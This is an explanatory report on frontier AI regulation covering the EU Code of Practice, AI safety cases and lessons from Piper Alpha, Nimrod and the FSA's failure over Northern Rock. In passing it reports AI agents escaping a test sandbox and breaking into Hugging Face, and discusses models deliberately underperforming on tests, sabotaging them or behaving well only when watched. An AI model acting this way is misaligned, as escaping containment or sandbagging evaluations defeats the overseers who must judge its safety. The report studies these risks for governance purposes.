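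The US government's response was another set of promises. On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The accord could bring in auditors before Illinois requires them in 2028, and unlike a single company's framework, it applies to the main American developers at once. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, and it sets no penalty for signatories that ignore it. However, a developer that falsely claimed an auditor had approved its controls on catastrophic risk could be breaking California's ban on misleading statements.

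## How prescriptive is the EU Code of Practice on AI safety?

The EU also expects developers to write safety frameworks, but it has a regulator that can act if a framework is poor. The EU's AI Act sets broad duties, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes how developers could meet them.

### What signing is worth

The duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. These models are normally above the Act's 10^25 threshold, but according to the law firm Steptoe, the Commission can add a smaller one on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. The duties can therefore cover a dangerous general-purpose model that a fixed threshold would miss.

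*Article 55* of the EU AI Act places four duties on the developer of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. The developer must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It must also protect the model and the equipment it runs on from cyberattack. On its own, Article 55 is close to principles-based regulation.

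In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed putting these models under untested rules and proposed mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct instead. Negotiators then added codes of practice to the EU AI Act in the final talks. *Article 56* lets the AI Office invite developers and national authorities to help draw them up, with support from civil society, universities and other experts. The Commission could have imposed common rules itself if no adequate code had been ready by 2 August 2025, which gave developers a reason to cooperate.

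The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is the only one of the Code's three chapters limited to models with systemic risk. Nine independent experts led the work, including Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote *From Principles to Rules*, and Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report.

A developer that signs the Code gets less legal protection than a provider inside Ofcom's safe harbour. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance in other ways. But its opening pages state that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, describes such codes as having "limited legal effect"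 and states that following them creates no presumption of conformity. So the AI Office could accept that a company had followed every measure in the Code and still find it in breach of the Act.

A developer that follows a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, would be presumed to comply with the AI Act obligations it covers. No such standard appears to exist yet for frontier models. A developer that neither signs the Code nor follows a standard has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

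Because following the Code does not guarantee compliance with the AI Act, its drafters were under less pressure than Ofcom to be precise. Many measures only have to be "appropriate" or "state of the art". Samwald and colleagues define the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond what developers already accept as best practice. This standard rises as the field advances, without anyone amending the Code, but it gives companies less certainty about what they must do.

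### Finding the risks and deciding how much is too much

The first of the chapter's ten commitments is to write a safety framework. The framework describes how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk, when it will run quick tests during a model's life, and which safeguards each level of risk would require. The company must also estimate when it will build a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far. It sends the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the framework. It reviews the framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if, for example, a serious incident suggests the risks are no longer acceptable.

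The second commitment is to identify risks, and here the Code is at its firmest. Every signatory must consider four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people making high-stakes decisions

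A signatory cannot leave out one of these risks because it thinks the risk is low, whereas a provider can avoid many of Ofcom's measures by judging its risk to be low. The signatory must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, then write scenarios for how each could cause harm.

Under the third commitment, the company analyses every risk it has identified. Its testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's dangerous abilities as the people who might misuse it. They should also take steps to prevent the model from deceiving them, for instance if it deliberately does badly on tests. The Code treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations. The company then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and may use a label such as "moderate" instead of a number.

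Qualified outsiders must also evaluate the model, unless it is at least as safe as one the company has already assessed, or the company looked early for evaluators and could not find any. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty. After release, it must normally give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and it usually cannot delay their findings for more than 30 business days. The company chooses the evaluators and makes the first judgement on whether an exception applies.

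The fourth commitment is to decide whether the risks are acceptable, which the company judges against risk levels it sets itself, based on what a model can do. The levels must be measurable, and at least one must be above anything the model has reached. The company explains why its levels keep the risk acceptable and adds a margin for error. OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds are levels of this kind. One signatory might decide that helping a novice make a known pathogen is unacceptable, while another might set its limit at helping an expert design a new one. They could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and both could be following the Code if they justified their choices well enough.

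Signatories promise to develop, release or use a model only if they find its risks acceptable, and otherwise to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it. The Code has no exception for a company whose competitors do not take these steps, so the promise still applies to Anthropic, a signatory that has dropped its own pledge to pause. However, a company that sets its own criteria for acceptable risk could try to justify looser ones by pointing to its competitors.

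### Safeguards and security

The two commitments on protective measures differ sharply in how detailed they are. The fifth, on safety, calls for safeguards that hold up when people try to defeat them. It lists eight examples, such as filtering the training data, monitoring what users ask for and releasing a model in stages, but none is compulsory.

The sixth commitment, on security, comes closest to Ofcom's hash-matching measure. Each signatory defines a "Security Goal", in which it specifies the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include insiders, and outside groups roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and good equipment. That description closely follows the middle of five attacker levels in a 2024 report by RAND, a research organisation.

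An appendix then lists objectives and a method for each. To protect a model's unreleased weights (the numbers that make it work), the company should keep a register of every device that stores them, encrypt them with at least 256-bit security, and check who has access at least every six months. It should also run models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and vet staff who could reach the weights. As under Ofcom's codes, a company may use another method, but it has to meet the same objective and justify the change to the AI Office.

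Sandboxes also show the limits of a detailed list. The Code had included them for a year when OpenAI's agents escaped a supposedly isolated test environment in July 2026. The appendix recommends sandboxes to stop a model copying itself elsewhere, but does not specify how strong they must be or how to test them, so an inspector using only the appendix could confirm that a sandbox existed but not whether it would contain a model.

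The security commitment does not apply to a model if anyone can download a more capable one. It also ends when a developer publishes the model's weights, since they no longer need protection from theft.

### Reports, roles and records

The seventh commitment requires the company to write a Model Report before releasing a model, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change its mind. The report must include the test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and any reports by outside evaluators. The company must update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months unless little has changed.

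The AI Office does not have to approve anything before a model is released. It receives the Model Report by the day the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the office considers the company to be acting in good faith and has an interim version. People could therefore be using a dangerous model before any official has read the developer's reasons for thinking it safe.

The eighth commitment requires a company to make some people responsible for overseeing and managing systemic risk, and others for monitoring and checking that work. One part works like a small safe harbour, because a company is presumed to have met the measure if it adopts a suggested structure. In that structure, a board committee oversees risk and at least one executive who monitors it has no role in building products. The drafters could be specific because companies have long organised risk management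 in this way.

Under the ninth commitment, signatories report serious incidents. The deadline for the first report runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, directly or indirectly.

| What the model led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or theft of model weights | 5 days |
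| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting deadline starts running once the company has a reasonable suspicion. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The break-in at Hugging Face fits the second row much more easily than it fits California's definitions. OpenAI concluded on 20 July 2026 that its agents were probably responsible, so a first report would have been due by 25 July. The deadline for reporting a death is surprisingly long, though, given that New York and Illinois allow 72 hours for serious incidents.

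Under the tenth commitment, a signatory documents how the model is built, how it tested the model and which safeguards it uses, and keeps these records for at least ten years after release. It publishes summaries of its framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, so the public may see much less than the AI Office.

### Sorting the commitments

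Ofcom's three types of measure don't cover the Code well, because much of it requires companies to write something down and send it to somebody. The table therefore adds a fourth type, the procedural duty, which requires a company to carry out or record a step without specifying what the result must be. Several commitments mix types, and for these the table gives the type that describes most of the text.

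| Commitment | Main type | What the Code fixes | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Framework | Procedural | Topics, yearly review, copy to the AI Office | The policies in it |
| 2. Identifying risks | Specific for four risks, procedural for the rest | The four named risks | Which others count |
| 3. Analysing risks | General | Outside evaluation, with two exceptions | Tests, evaluators and estimates |
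| 4. Accepting risks | Outcomes-based | No going ahead with unacceptable risk | What is acceptable |
| 5. Safety safeguards | General | They must withstand attack | Which safeguards to use |
| 6. Security | Outcomes-based, with specific default methods | Minimum attackers and a list of objectives | Stronger goals and alternative methods |
| 7. Model Reports | Procedural | Contents and deadlines | The argument that the model is safe |
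| 8. Responsibility | General | The roles to fill | Who fills them |
| 9. Incident reports | Procedural | Deadlines and contents | The response to the incident |
| 10. Records | Procedural | What to keep, and for how long | Most of what to publish |

The Code mostly prescribes a process of self-assessment. The developer identifies a risk, measures it, decides how much is acceptable, chooses the safeguards and explains its decisions to the AI Office. Even the fourth commitment, which is outcomes-based in form, lets the developer define the outcome.

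The main exceptions are the four named risks, outside evaluation, the security list and the incident deadlines. The security list and the deadlines draw on knowledge that has little to do with AI, since companies already encrypt valuable data and regulators in many industries set reporting deadlines. Ofcom would probably approve of being specific here, because it prefers specific measures where a remedy is settled. Naming the four risks required a judgement about AI, but no agreement on how to deal with them.

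Even the more demanding parts of the Code often had precedents. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compared the third draft's safety measures with companies' published policies and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures. A matching passage is weak evidence that a company does what it describes, but the overlap suggests that the Code, like much of Ofcom's, brings together existing practice.

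The Code can still change what companies do, as OpenAI's inclusion of harmful manipulation in its legal framework suggests. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the chapter could become a minimum standard of practice that influences expectations well beyond Europe. Self-assessment is also a stronger check when an official can compare several companies' assessments and rely on the duty in Article 55 if one is poor.

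### How the drafts changed

The Code went through three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the working group chairs said they had mainly refined the commitments, measures and key performance indicators. The indicators were meant to show whether a signatory was keeping its commitments. Article 56 of the AI Act asks for them "as appropriate", but the final safety chapter has none. An inspector therefore has fewer specific criteria for judging a company's compliance.

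The third draft had 16 safety and security commitments, and the final version has ten. Much of the reduction came from merging commitments. For example, outside evaluation no longer has its own commitment, but an appendix on testing still requires it. Protection from retaliation for employees who raise concerns was weakened more, going from a separate commitment to one of seven examples of a healthy risk culture, although the EU's whistleblowing law still applies.

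Companies and campaigners wanted opposite changes. Companies argued that the drafts demanded more than the AI Act did, and in February 2025 Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, called the Code a step in the wrong direction. The final version partly addresses the companies' objections. Smaller companies can report in less detail, and the drafters agreed that a company should be recognised for showing equal or better safety by cheaper means. But they kept outside evaluation, which some large developers had resisted.

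Campaign groups and several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act complained that the third draft made it optional to assess risks such as large-scale discrimination. In the final version, signatories must consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks. They must put such a risk through the full process only if it is specific to the most capable models, affects the EU market significantly and can spread widely. Samwald and colleagues take these conditions from the Act's definition of systemic risk, which limited how far the drafters could meet the critics' demands. A biased hiring tool built on an ordinary model would probably fall outside the chapter, even if it harmed many people.

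The final Code came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline. About 21 months passed between the first draft and the date when the Commission could enforce the duties, which is longer than any of Ofcom's rounds so far. But the duties began to apply in August 2025, about nine months after the first draft.

### Who signed

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller firms that probably have no model covered by the safety chapter.

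xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. In its case the part about catastrophic risk was easier to accept than the part about training data. Meta refused to sign at all. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. None of the large Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, is on the list either.

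A developer that refuses to sign the Code still has the duties in Article 55, and has to persuade the Commission that its own approach is adequate, just as a provider using alternative measures in the UK has to persuade Ofcom. But signing guarantees so little that it adds less certainty about compliance than following Ofcom's codes does. That may have made it easier for Meta to refuse.

### The first requests for information

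The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine for inadequate safeguards is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Under the Online Safety Act the ceiling is 10%. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that developers have longer to comply for models they released before August 2025.

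The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and post-release monitoring. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate a model itself. That power matters in a system based on self-assessment because it lets the regulator check a developer's results against its own.

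In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients of requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a report by Euronews, reports that the AI Office had considered the documents volunteered by the two companies insufficient. A request does not mean that a company has broken the law, and the Commission does not appear to have announced any finding against either of them.

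Virkkunen also argued that a company should not put a system on the market if it calls that system very dangerous, the Rhein-Zeitung reports. The Code, however, allows a developer to release a model with dangerous abilities if the developer judges that its safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra in September.

Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the break-ins of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny. One likely difficulty is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before release, and the companies' models broke out during tests. But Article 55 requires developers to reduce systemic risks that stem from a model's development, and the Code applies to a model's whole life. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links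 to an earlier report that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the Act, so the company seems to have assumed that the Act might apply.

The Code has not changed in response, and the Commission still publishes the July 2025 version. Under Article 56, the AI Office is meant to encourage reviews, but there is no set date for one. For now, the AI Office can adjust how companies apply the Code through guidance and through the Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories that it chairs. Virkkunen told reporters that the Commission also draws on a scientific panel of 60 experts when it advises companies on how to evaluate their models and how long to spend on it. These adjustments are quicker than redrafting, but officials and the companies they supervise would settle much of the detail between themselves, with less public debate than the drafts received.

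## How does a safety case regime leave the method to the company?

Under the EU Code, a developer sends the AI Office its reasons for thinking a model is safe, but it can release the model without waiting for a reply. Under a safety case regime, a company chooses its own safety measures but has to persuade a regulator that they are good enough before it can start operating. The North Sea oil industry shows why British regulators adopted this approach.

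### Piper Alpha

On the night of 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform, started a pump without knowing that a safety valve had been removed for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded. The fire then burst the pipelines that linked the platform to its neighbours, and gas from them fed the fire. The disaster killed 167 people.

The government asked Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, to investigate. His November 1990 report criticised both Occidental, the company that ran the platform, and the Department of Energy's safety inspectors, according to the Oil & Gas Journal (1990). The department still relied on narrow, prescriptive regulations made under a 1971 Act. Parliament had moved towards broad goals for workplace safety in 1974, but The Independent reports that crucial regulations under the newer law never applied to the North Sea. Cullen thought the department's approach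 had held back offshore safety by "many years".

A list of required equipment can fail to address dangers like the one on Piper Alpha, which came from the way maintenance, the handover between shifts and the neighbouring platforms affected each other. The company running the platform was in the best position to see that. The government accepted all 106 of Cullen's recommendations, moved responsibility for offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the regulator for most British workplaces, and introduced safety case regulations in 1992.

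### How the offshore regime works

The operator of each installation writes a safety case, in which it identifies the hazards that could cause a major accident and explains how it controls them. HSE specialists assess the document and can ask for more evidence. Baily (1996), an HSE official, explains in *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* that Cullen wanted the regulator to accept the case before operations began. The operator must then do what it said it would do. Even after acceptance, the operator remains responsible if its arrangements turn out to be inadequate.

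Operators originally had to resubmit their safety cases every three years. Offshore Technology's *Piper Alpha Disaster* notes that the government changed this in 2005, partly to reduce the burden. Operators now review the whole case at least every five years and need HSE's agreement for major changes in between.

The operator has to show that it has reduced risks "as low as reasonably practicable". British courts have long taken this to mean that a company must adopt a precaution unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a £2 million fire wall on a platform with 20 years left to run would halve the yearly chance of a fire that kills 50 people, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. On average it would save half a life (50 × 0.0005 × 20). If officials value preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £1 million, so the wall fails a simple cost-benefit test.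 The operator would probably still have to build it, because a cost of twice the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate when so many people could die at once.

This calculation needs a probability, which is often hard to estimate even for oil platforms. *Offshore Safety Management Systems*, a critique of the regulations, lists quantitative risk assessment among the regulations' problems. Nobody has a credible estimate of the probability that a model will escape human control. An AI developer might instead have to explain why it had not taken each further precaution available, such as delaying a release or restricting who could use the model.

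Goals also need some detail before companies can work with them. *The lifecycle approach to hazard management*, by a BP employee, describes how the offshore operators' association agreed to develop guidance on fires and explosions with HSE and contractors. The industry therefore helped write much of the detail that a prescriptive regulator would have written alone. The AI industry may be starting to do something similar, as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a safety standards body by early 2027.

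### Do safety cases make industries safer?

No accident on a British platform since 1988 has come close to Piper Alpha's death toll. That is encouraging, but disasters on that scale are rare under any system, and much else changed at the same time. Operators spent an estimated £1 billion on improvements soon after the disaster, which may have made platforms safer regardless of the rules that followed. HSE had accepted a safety case for every installation by November 1995. *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (HSE, 1995) was published too early to show any effect on such rare accidents.

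Oil companies like the approach. In a survey reported by Offshore Engineer, 76% of respondents from the industry said goal-setting regulation was the most effective way to improve safety. The companies know the work well, but they also benefit from the freedom to choose their own methods.

The clearest failure happened in the Royal Air Force. In September 2006 a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and touched a very hot pipe. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, traced the accident to design flaws introduced from about 1969 onwards.

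The Nimrod's safety case, finished the year before the crash, should have caught the danger. The review's executive summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how everyone involved missed it. BAE Systems, which wrote most of the document, left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The fire hazard was in both groups. BAE deliberately did not tell its customer how much was unfinished. The Ministry of Defence team managing the aircraft then rated the fire hazard "tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

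The Nimrod safety case took almost four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. But nobody at the Nimrods' home base had helped to write it, and very few people there knew it existed. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that it was signed off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

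Haddon-Cave attributed much of this to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people writing its safety case were therefore filling in paperwork for a conclusion they already believed. He found the same habit across the military, where people writing safety cases tended to argue that equipment was safe instead of looking for what might make it unsafe. He recommended calling the documents "risk cases", keeping them short and having the people who operate and maintain the equipment help write them.

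The Ministry of Defence was also judging its own aircraft, whereas an oil company has to convince HSE. The government accepted almost all of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations and created a military aviation authority. But outside regulators can make similar mistakes. After a train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people in 1999, Cullen led another inquiry, which heard that railway auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether a safety case was any good. Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly.

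### A worked example for AI

A safety case combines a claim about what is safe and in what circumstances, evidence such as test results and records, and an argument explaining why the evidence supports the claim. Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, apply this structure to AI models. They insist that the claim must be about the outcome, that the system is safe enough. A developer that showed only that it had followed a standard or used the latest tests would not have made a safety case.

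Suppose a developer wants to release a chatbot and claims that it will not give members of the public serious help with making a nerve agent. The table gives a simplified, invented version of the argument for this claim.

| Step | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The help that matters | An untrained person would need help with planning the work, adapting it to the equipment available and finding out what went wrong | Past cases and interviews with chemists |
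| 2. The tests | A model that could give this help could also pass tests that use harmless chemicals but need the same skills | Trained chemists pass the tests and novices fail them |
| 3. The result | The model failed all 60 attempts, even with its refusals switched off and experts writing its instructions | Full test records |
| 4. Use after release | Users cannot retrain the model, and the company will repeat the tests before giving it new tools | Access controls and a testing plan |

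In the first two steps, the company argues that a dangerous model would pass the tests. In the third, it argues that this model fails them and so is not dangerous in this way. The fourth step is needed because the company tested the model before release, and people will use it afterwards.

The argument holds only if every step does. If the developer were 90% sure of each of the four steps, and the steps were independent, it could be only 66% sure that all four held. Even 60 failures in 60 attempts leave some doubt, because a model with a true success rate of 5% would fail all 60 about one time in 20. A 5% success rate could matter a great deal if thousands of people asked for help.

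Step 3 also depends on how hard the testers tried. A model may need better instructions, more time or extra software to show what it can do, and it might deliberately do badly if it recognises a test. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the original version, warns that no small team can draw out a model's abilities as thoroughly as the internet will after release. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, thinks fundamental limits on red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its flaws, can make safety assessments invalid. Developers can leave a margin by treating a model as dangerous well before it passes the tests for dangerous abilities, but nobody knows how large the margin should be.

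Step 2 is weak if the tests are a poor substitute for the real task. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a policy for developers whose models are below the frontier, sets deliberately cautious scores for triggering further action because simple benchmarks are "only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities". In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, AI gave novices no clear advantage, so written tests would have exaggerated the danger. A test could also be harder than the real task, so a model that failed it could still help a poisoner.

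Step 1 fails if the company has overlooked a way of causing the harm. Kasirzadeh points out that several models together might cause a catastrophe that none would cause alone. A criminal could use one chatbot for planning and another to solve practical problems, and each developer might have an honest safety case for its own model.

This kind of argument, which relies on a model being too weak to cause harm, gets harder to make as models improve. OpenAI could not have used it for cyberattacks with GPT-6 Astra, which it had rated Critical. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe three other kinds of argument:

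- control measures would stop the model from causing a catastrophe even if it tried
- the model could cause one but is trustworthy enough not to
- an AI adviser that has earned people's trust judges the model to be safe

The evidence for these arguments is harder to get. A test can show that a model fails a task, but good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it behaves when it detects no monitoring. Trusting an AI adviser also requires a separate safety case for it.

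The UK's AI Security Institute has tried to make the method more practical. It published templates in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site that uses machine-written summaries. One template applies an argument like the one in the table to cyberattacks. But there is no settled way to make an AI safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compare AI proposals with long experience in other safety-critical industries and find significant limitations in the AI work. All three are at the University of York, where researchers have studied safety cases for decades.

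### OpenAI's proposal

On 28 September 2026, about ten weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper said that structured safety documentation should be required before anyone continued a frontier training run that used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI treats that as an aspiration because each new level of ability makes models behave in ways that are harder to analyse than the behaviour of an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

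The guidelines include several protections against a Nimrod-style paper exercise. Bu's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes them:

- A colleague writes a dissent that looks for holes in the safety case, and the training team has to respond.
- The head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the case, and any of them can stop the run.
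- Internal auditors get enough access to check whether the case is true.
- If staff find a new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, they start a plan to pause every affected run.

The dissent addresses a concern Haddon-Cave also raised, that organisations often have someone to write a safety case but nobody with the skills to challenge it. The plan for pausing training also allows for the case to stop being true, whereas the Nimrod document was filed away and not revisited.

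The proposal covers much less than an offshore safety case. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that it applies only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of models inside or outside the company. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called it a good aspirational list but did not think that doing everything on it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He has a point, because a list of good practices is evidence about a process, and Buhl and colleagues want an argument about the result. He also wanted OpenAI to count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if it was prevented, which would give a company more warnings to learn from.

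OpenAI says it has since introduced safety cases, but everyone with a veto works for the company and shares its interest in finishing the run. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left and argued in October that the main problem was culture. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he thought the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, and that new rules would not be enough. Similar pressure could make dissent a formality.

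### How this differs from Ofcom's codes

The biggest difference is who has to justify the safety measures. Ofcom has to justify the measures in its codes, and only a provider that departs from them has to argue that its own measures are good enough. In a safety case regime, every company has to make that argument before it can operate.

This matters most for a novel risk. Suppose researchers discover that models can sabotage the tests meant to catch them. Under Ofcom's approach, adding a measure to address this could take well over a year. Under a safety case regime, the developer would have to address it in its next submission, because its evidence would no longer support its claim. The developer would also have to look for such problems itself, since no official list would limit its duty. The Nimrod case shows that a company can still miss or play down a hazard, so the regulator also needs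 to look for hazards itself.

This flexibility makes the regulator's job harder. An Ofcom inspector can check whether a service has installed hash-matching, but an AI assessor would have to judge whether a test was a fair substitute for a real attack and whether the company had tried hard enough to get the model to succeed at it. The regulator would need its own testers. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators currently have limited expertise and access to information, and want governments to build up that capacity urgently. The 2008 financial crisis also showed the danger of weak supervision.

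The regulator's workload might be manageable because there are few developers. For illustration, if five companies each submitted four models a year, and each safety case took ten specialists three months, the regulator would need about 50 specialists working full time. It would also have to work much faster than HSE. An oil platform may operate for decades, whereas OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, the month after its predecessor. A developer could reuse parts of an earlier case, such as its protection against theft, but it would have to repeat the tests of the model itself.

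Refusing a safety case would be difficult even for a regulator that understood it. HSE could tell an operator to add a fire wall, but an unconvinced AI regulator might be unable to say what would convince it, because the science might not exist. It would then have to delay a product worth billions of pounds indefinitely or accept an argument it did not believe. Ministers worried about losing ground to other countries would probably press it to accept. The law would need to establish in advance that an unproven claim is a reason to refuse, and protect officials who refused for that reason. It could also let the regulator accept a narrower claim, for example by allowing release to a few hundred vetted users while the developer gathered better evidence.

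## Why did principles-based financial regulation fail in 2008?

People who oppose relying on broad duties in a fast-changing industry usually point to Britain's experience with the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which regulated banks, insurers and investment firms from 2001 until 2013. The FSA practised principles-based regulation, setting broad standards and leaving firms to work out how to meet them, but abandoned this approach after the banking crisis.

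### Eleven principles

The FSA's rulebook had 11 Principles for Businesses at the top, each only a sentence or so long, and several thousand pages of more detailed rules underneath. The principles required firms to maintain adequate financial resources and treat customers fairly, among other things. From about 2005 the FSA set out to rely more on the principles. According to Compliance Week, John Tiner, the FSA's chief executive until 2007, wanted them to replace many of the detailed rules. For example, the FSA cut its own money laundering rules to two pages and relied on guidance from an industry group.

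*The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2010) describes four reasons the Financial Services Authority (FSA) gave for preferring principles to detailed rules. Detailed rules had failed to stop firms from selling people unsuitable products, and they went out of date quickly as markets changed. Senior managers and small firms found them hard to use. A thick rulebook also encouraged people to follow the wording of the rules and forget their purpose. People who want broad duties for frontier AI now make much the same case.

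Politicians also wanted light regulation because London was competing with New York for financial business, and they promoted the "light touch" as an advantage. Adair Turner, who became the FSA's chairman in 2008, told MPs that nobody had pressed the FSA to look harder at banks' business models, and that it had instead been pressed to explain why it was so intrusive.

In practice, supervisors focused on whether a bank had suitable procedures and reporting lines, and left its strategy to its managers. Hector Sants, Tiner's successor, later said that people had not seen it as the regulator's job to question a firm's overall business strategy, according to *People should be frightened of FSA, says Sants*. In the FSA's early years, its leaders had told firms that it would not punish them for breaching a principle unless they had also breached a specific rule. It later began to do so, and by 2007/08,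 44% of its enforcement actions relied only on principles.

### Northern Rock

Northern Rock was a mortgage lender in Newcastle that had grown very quickly. It raised most of its money from financial markets instead of savers, partly by selling bundles of its mortgages to investors. It had to keep renewing this funding, so it was in trouble when lending in the markets largely stopped in August 2007. On the evening of 13 September the BBC reported that the Bank of England was giving it emergency support. Queues formed outside branches the next day, in the first run on a British bank since Victorian times. The government had to guarantee its deposits to stop the run.

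The *Select Committee on Treasury Fifth Report*, published by a committee of MPs in January 2008, blamed the directors most, for a "reckless business model", but also found that the FSA had "systematically failed in its regulatory duty".

Sants had already asked the FSA's internal auditors to examine its supervision of the bank between January 2005 and 9 August 2007. A bank of this importance was supposed to get "close and continuous" supervision, which meant regularly reassessing its risks as new problems arose. Moore (2008), in *The blame game*, reports what the auditors found:

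| Period | Who supervised Northern Rock | "Close and continuous" meetings |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | A department that mainly supervised insurers | None |
| 2006 | The same department until June, then a team whose only other major firm was an insurance group | One |
| January to 9 August 2007 | The same team until February, then one that supervised other banks | Seven |

Five of the eight meetings took place on a single day, and two were by telephone. The five largest retail banks averaged 43 each over the same months of 2007. Northern Rock was also the only firm in the FSA's "high impact" group without a risk mitigation programme, the FSA's plan for getting a firm to deal with its main risks.

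According to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*, three successive heads of department were responsible for Northern Rock, and none of them met its senior managers. Their division was busy with several large takeovers and new rules on bank capital. In February 2006 an FSA panel reviewed the bank and decided that its next full review could wait three years instead of two. The supervisors had given the panel everything the FSA's procedures required, but that did not include any serious financial analysis. The panel therefore had no comparison showing how much more the bank depended on markets than its competitors did.

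The principle on adequate financial resources applied to Northern Rock throughout. To judge whether the bank was complying, FSA supervisors had to ask what would happen if investors stopped lending to it, but they never pursued that question properly with its managers.

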